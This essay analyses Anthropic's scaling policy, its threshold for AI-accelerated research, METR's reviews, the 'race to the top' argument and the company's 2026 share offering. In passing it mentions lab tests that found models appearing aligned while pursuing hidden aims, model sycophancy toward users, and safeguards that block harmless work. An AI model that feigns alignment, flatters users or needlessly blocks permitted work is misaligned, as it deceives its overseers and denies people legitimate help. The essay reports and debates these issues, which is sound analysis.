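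Kaplan's caveat held up much better. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes Anthropic as saying the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but conceded that ruling this out now took more subjective judgement than it would like.

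Mann's interview came seven months before the rewrite, so it can't show whether he supported it.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

By the summer of 2026, the threshold for AI research was in the grey area. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation.

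Doubling the rate here means making two years' progress in one. Because the gains multiply, the yearly figure has to be squared, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, the doubled rate would be about 81-fold. The 2025 version used a baseline of 35-fold, combining 4.2-fold growth in computing power, 2.8-fold better algorithms and a roughly threefold gain from later training, which put its threshold at around 1,000-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

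METR had already found a weakness in how Anthropic assessed this danger. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* said the argument in the company's February report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

The August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the revised threshold took effect. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

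In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was arithmetically defensible, but it was misleading as a warning because it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company felt.

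Outsiders can't check this properly. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it did a separate review on weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

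On 10 November, five days after METR's criticism, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share-offering document that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the 10 November one was about the direction of the company's research. The policy's wording supports this, because "observe or expect" allows Anthropic to rely on a forecast.

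Under the 2025 text, a model that crossed the equivalent threshold would have needed at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop a state from stealing its weights. In the 2026 text, Anthropic recommends comparable security for the whole industry, but its own commitments are to ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, systematic alignment tests and risk reports with outside review. It has to delay a model only if the conditions about its competitors apply, and Anthropic decides whether they do.

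## Commercial pressure and the safety mission

Under the revised RSP, Anthropic can keep developing AI when careless rivals are close behind, so its safety mission depends heavily on whether it can make those rivals more careful. The founders think it can, through what they call a "race to the top". In "Building Anthropic", one of them calls this a bet and admits that "things could go wrong".

Several founders contribute to the argument, which goes roughly like this:

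1. Companies copy whatever makes a competitor successful.
2. Customers, regulators and talented recruits often prefer safer AI, so safety can help a company succeed.
3. If Anthropic succeeds partly because of its safety work, its rivals will copy that work.
4. A safety-minded company that stays out of the market, or fails in it, cannot show that AI can be both safe and competitive. It also leaves the decisions to people who care less about safety.
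5. Anthropic should therefore compete at the frontier, make money and let others copy its safety methods.

One founder criticises the idea that it is virtuous to "nobly fail" by making impractical sacrifices to prove one's purity, and thinks such gestures only take influence away from careful people. Another says Anthropic must be "even more careful not to be crying wolf" by announcing that innovation has to stop, because rivals need to believe they can accept the same limits and still compete.

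Dario Amodei says others will follow "if you can find these kind of win-wins". The argument is therefore strong for safety measures that also improve the product, but much weaker for measures that reduce sales and mainly protect people who aren't customers.

For those harder cases, the founders rely on every team, not only the leaders, to face the trade-offs. One says that everything the company does will be "suboptimal", and that each employee should confront the same trade-offs from "a particular post". This should make decisions better informed, but it doesn't settle whether safety or revenue takes priority when they conflict.

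### Mann on safety and progress

Mann at first expected to have to choose between safety and progress. In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, he says the company has since found the relationship to be "convex", meaning that work on one helps the other. This is more optimistic than the founders' talk of constant trade-offs. But he also says that things will not go well "if we just do sort of the economically maximizing set of actions", so he doesn't think profit and safety always coincide.

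One of his examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He says Claude is among the least sycophantic models because Anthropic worked on alignment and didn't treat user engagement as the main goal. That may make a better product in the long run, but Anthropic gives up an easy way to please users now.

Mann also argues that without an "economic engine" and products that people use all over the world, Anthropic would lack the public attention, policy influence and revenue it needs for its safety work. He says he started the product team and "convinced the whole company" that it needed a product instead of being only a research company.

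Nobody in the video confirms this, but it fits what others say about the early days. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that at the start "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". Somebody may plausibly have had to argue for a product, but the quote doesn't show that it was Mann who won the argument.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Policy influence has been harder to gain. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company in July as isolated, even though other labs increasingly shared its main worry, that AI is advancing faster than industry or government can safely control.

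### Constitutional AI

Mann's main example of safety work that helps the product is Constitutional AI, a way of training a model to follow a written list of principles. Anthropic took some of the principles from sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service, and wrote many of them itself. Mann explains the procedure step by step:

1. Given a request, such as "write me a story", the developers first work out which principles apply. One might rule out hate speech, and another might forbid revealing someone's passwords.
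2. The model writes an answer.
3. The model checks its answer against the relevant principle. If the answer complies, nothing changes.
4. If it doesn't comply, the model criticises the answer and rewrites it.
5. The developers remove the first draft and the criticism, and train the model to give the corrected answer straight away.

The idea sounded "incredibly crazy" to one of the founders when Kaplan first proposed it. Kaplan recalls in the video that the early versions were complicated, and that the team simplified them by relying on models' skill at multiple-choice exams. He probably means that a model can pick the best of several answers if a prompt tells it what to look for. Its choices can then guide training in place of human ratings, an approach known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

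Mann sees two commercial benefits. Customers can read the principles and decide whether they trust the model. Alignment research also shaped Claude's character, which he says people loved in Claude 3 Opus, the 2024 model that first brought Anthropic to the frontier. He credits Amanda Askell and others at Anthropic with working out how a model should handle difficult conversations, including how to refuse a request without making the person feel shut down. He thinks this matters for extreme risks too, because a safe AI has to understand what people mean, not just what they literally say.

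Good manners plausibly help a model sell, but the link between sales and reducing extreme risks is weaker. Mann himself raises the objection that a model can't correct mistakes it can't detect, and he says laboratory tests have found models that appear aligned while pursuing some other aim. Such a model could write answers that satisfy every principle. Constitutional AI is therefore good evidence that some safety work pays for itself, but not that the work needed to address the worst dangers will.

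### Holding back computer use

Mann's other example is a product Anthropic chose not to release. Computer use lets a model operate a computer as a person would. Anthropic first offered it only as a reference implementation (a working example for developers) through its API, which other companies use to build software on Claude. Mann says the company had also built a consumer prototype but "couldn't figure out how to meet the safety bar" that would let people trust it.

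He tells this story to answer the charge that Anthropic talks about danger to get attention. He says that if the company had wanted hype, it could have told everyone that Claude could now use their computers. The example shows some restraint, because a consumer launch would have attracted far more attention than a tool for developers.

But the restraint was limited, because Anthropic still sold the ability to businesses. Mann says many of them used it for safe purposes such as automated software testing. Caution was also in the company's interest, since a consumer agent that misused people's passwords would have been terrible for its reputation.

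Mann meant the delay to be temporary. He calls computer use "our huge opportunity" because customers will hand over their credentials only to an agent they trust, and he expected impressive releases "soonish". A better test of his argument is why Anthropic eventually releases such a product. The release would support him if it happened because defences had improved, but it would support his critics if Anthropic was trying to keep up with a rival.

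### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

The founders say the race to the top is already working. Dario Amodei claims that within a few months of Anthropic's RSP, the three most prominent AI companies had similar policies. He says Anthropic's example also spread in interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. Jack Clark adds that other labs copied the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for severe security risks, "almost immediately".

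The case for the safety policies is the stronger of the two, because rivals published theirs after Anthropic did. *Two Anthropics* notes that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks resemble the RSP, but adds that large labs under similar regulatory pressure might have developed such policies in parallel.

The founders left the general framework to Christiano because they thought rivals would be reluctant to copy a competitor. If they were right, the spread of these policies owes a lot to an outside standard, which also weakens the founders' explanation. If Anthropic first reached the frontier with Claude 3 Opus in 2024, as Mann says, it had little commercial success for rivals to imitate in 2023. It may well have influenced them by adopting its policy first, but that is different from market pressure.

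Clark's claim about red teams has weaker support. In an online discussion of the video, a commenter who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities at another lab recalled that all three leading companies began work on them in the summer of 2022. The commenter thought the idea came from colleagues and knew of no close copy of Anthropic's team elsewhere. Another commenter remembered a proposal for such tests from April 2022 but no teams running them by August. Both relied on memory, and Clark may have had different work in mind. The viewer who published notes on the video gave Anthropic "a little credit" for the spread of safety policies and doubted that it deserved any for labs' cooperation with government safety institutes.

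It is also unclear what rivals will copy when safety is expensive. Kaplan defended dropping the old pause commitment by arguing that less careful labs would carry on. The newsletter Memorandum, which cites his remarks to TIME, calls the logic coherent but notes that participants in every arms race have used it. Clark later co-wrote a report arguing for a slowdown, but according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same.

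This limits the race to the top without contradicting it. Anthropic expects rivals to imitate safety measures they can afford, but no longer expects them to follow it into a costly pause. By September 2026 the wider industry seemed to agree. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own, and wanted governments and other outsiders to impose restraint on everyone.

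### Why customers choose Claude

Daniela Amodei says in the video that customers often tell Anthropic, "We're going with Claude because we know it's safer." She explains that they don't want models that make things up or are easy to trick into ignoring their rules. Kahn likewise argues that the company's focus on safety helps it win over big business.

This is some evidence that customers care about safety, although people on a sales call may say what the seller wants to hear. The viewer doubted that Claude was safer in these respects. More importantly, "safety" here mostly means reliability. A bank that buys Claude benefits when the model stops inventing figures. It benefits much less from safeguards that stop a stranger from making a bioweapon, and may find them a nuisance if they block harmless work. Markets are good at rewarding reliability, but the race to the top also has to spread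 safeguards against misuse.

Events in 2026 suggest that performance mattered more to buyers than either kind. Axios found in July that business customers were still paying premium prices "despite the backlash over cost and restrictions", while Anthropic's models ranked at the top of most independent benchmarks. When growth slowed in the third quarter, Mowshowitz attributed it largely to a period of weaker model quality compared with rivals. He says people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Revenue still rose by 45% in three months, but customers who chose Claude mainly for safety would have had less reason to waver when a competitor became more capable.

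### The charge that Anthropic sped up the race

Critics say that Anthropic has sped up the AI race and broken expectations it had set. According to them, Dario Amodei gave at least two early investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier. One person who spoke with him in October 2022 came away believing that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones.

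Anthropic's early behaviour fitted that account. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began offering it to the public only once the gap with other available models had narrowed. It also wrote that it had to avoid letting safety-motivated research speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. Mann's remark that Anthropic was "finally" there suggests that he, at least, saw this as an achievement rather than an awkward change of plan.

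Some employees have replied that holding back was the company's strategy at the time and never an explicit commitment. That could be true, since the critics rely mostly on people's memories of private conversations. But if several well-informed people took it for a policy, Anthropic should have said so clearly when it changed course. Broken expectations matter more for Anthropic than for most companies because its founders say in the video that trust and credibility are "more important than any particular policy".

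It is harder to establish whether Anthropic sped up AI progress. *Two Anthropics* argues that to raise its rivals' safety standards, Anthropic has to remain competitive in the technology it calls dangerous, and that the faster it scales, the more its case depends on those rivals copying its safety practices. The blog post adds that rivals have less reason to copy them as Anthropic becomes a serious threat to their revenue. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, goes further, saying that Anthropic's share offering and the technology's breakneck pace bring an AI apocalypse closer.

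Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, which makes it hard to test both the critics' argument and the founders' claim to credit for other labs' policies. Still, when companies say competition prevents them from slowing down, another very strong competitor probably makes the problem worse. The best defence of Anthropic is that someone else would have taken its place and been less careful.

An Anthropic spokesperson says in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that the company set out "to show that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remains true to this vision.

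### The share offering and the strain inside Anthropic

The commercial side of that vision has succeeded. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq, in what Huxiu's *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026) calls the largest public offering in history. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, but Nolan reports that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by late November. Each of the seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares at $83, for about $280 million. That was around 1.4% of a typical founder's holding, so their wealth still depends heavily on the share price.

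Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives it some legal room to resist shareholders. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), argues that Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to prevent that situation.

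But a company that is allowed to put its mission first isn't required to, and experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure public benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come when that benefit becomes costly. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Rohan Sharma (2026) suggests a practical version of that test, which is whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target.

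The founders hold a majority of ordinary votes, so the greatest pressure probably comes from the company's own plans. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power. That is nearly twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, so the company has to keep growing very fast. He also reads the share-offering document to mean that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more powerful AI. Anthropic warns in the document that it will lose to rivals without such self-improvement.

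On the day of the offering, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters wanted a ban on self-improving AI, which Anthropic has told investors it needs. If self-improving AI turned out to be too dangerous to pursue, Anthropic would have to give it up, and there is no obvious win-win in that case.

Nolan's report also describes a split between Anthropic and the AI safety community, which supplied most of the company's early staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Three former staff and two people familiar with Anthropic, which now has more than 5,000 employees, said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Five mostly unnamed sources can't establish how common the problem is, but their account helps balance the founders'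 praise for a culture they help to run.

Some departures suggest the same. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. In his letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't say exactly why he was leaving. According to *Mission as Management*, he also wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", but neither quotation describes a decision in which Anthropic chose money over safety.

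In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit in September and later joined the protest, says he has not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. That is fairly strong evidence in the company's favour, because he gave up his shares and has publicly attacked it. He worries about what comes next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he says, and he thinks excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China can help people justify pushing ahead.
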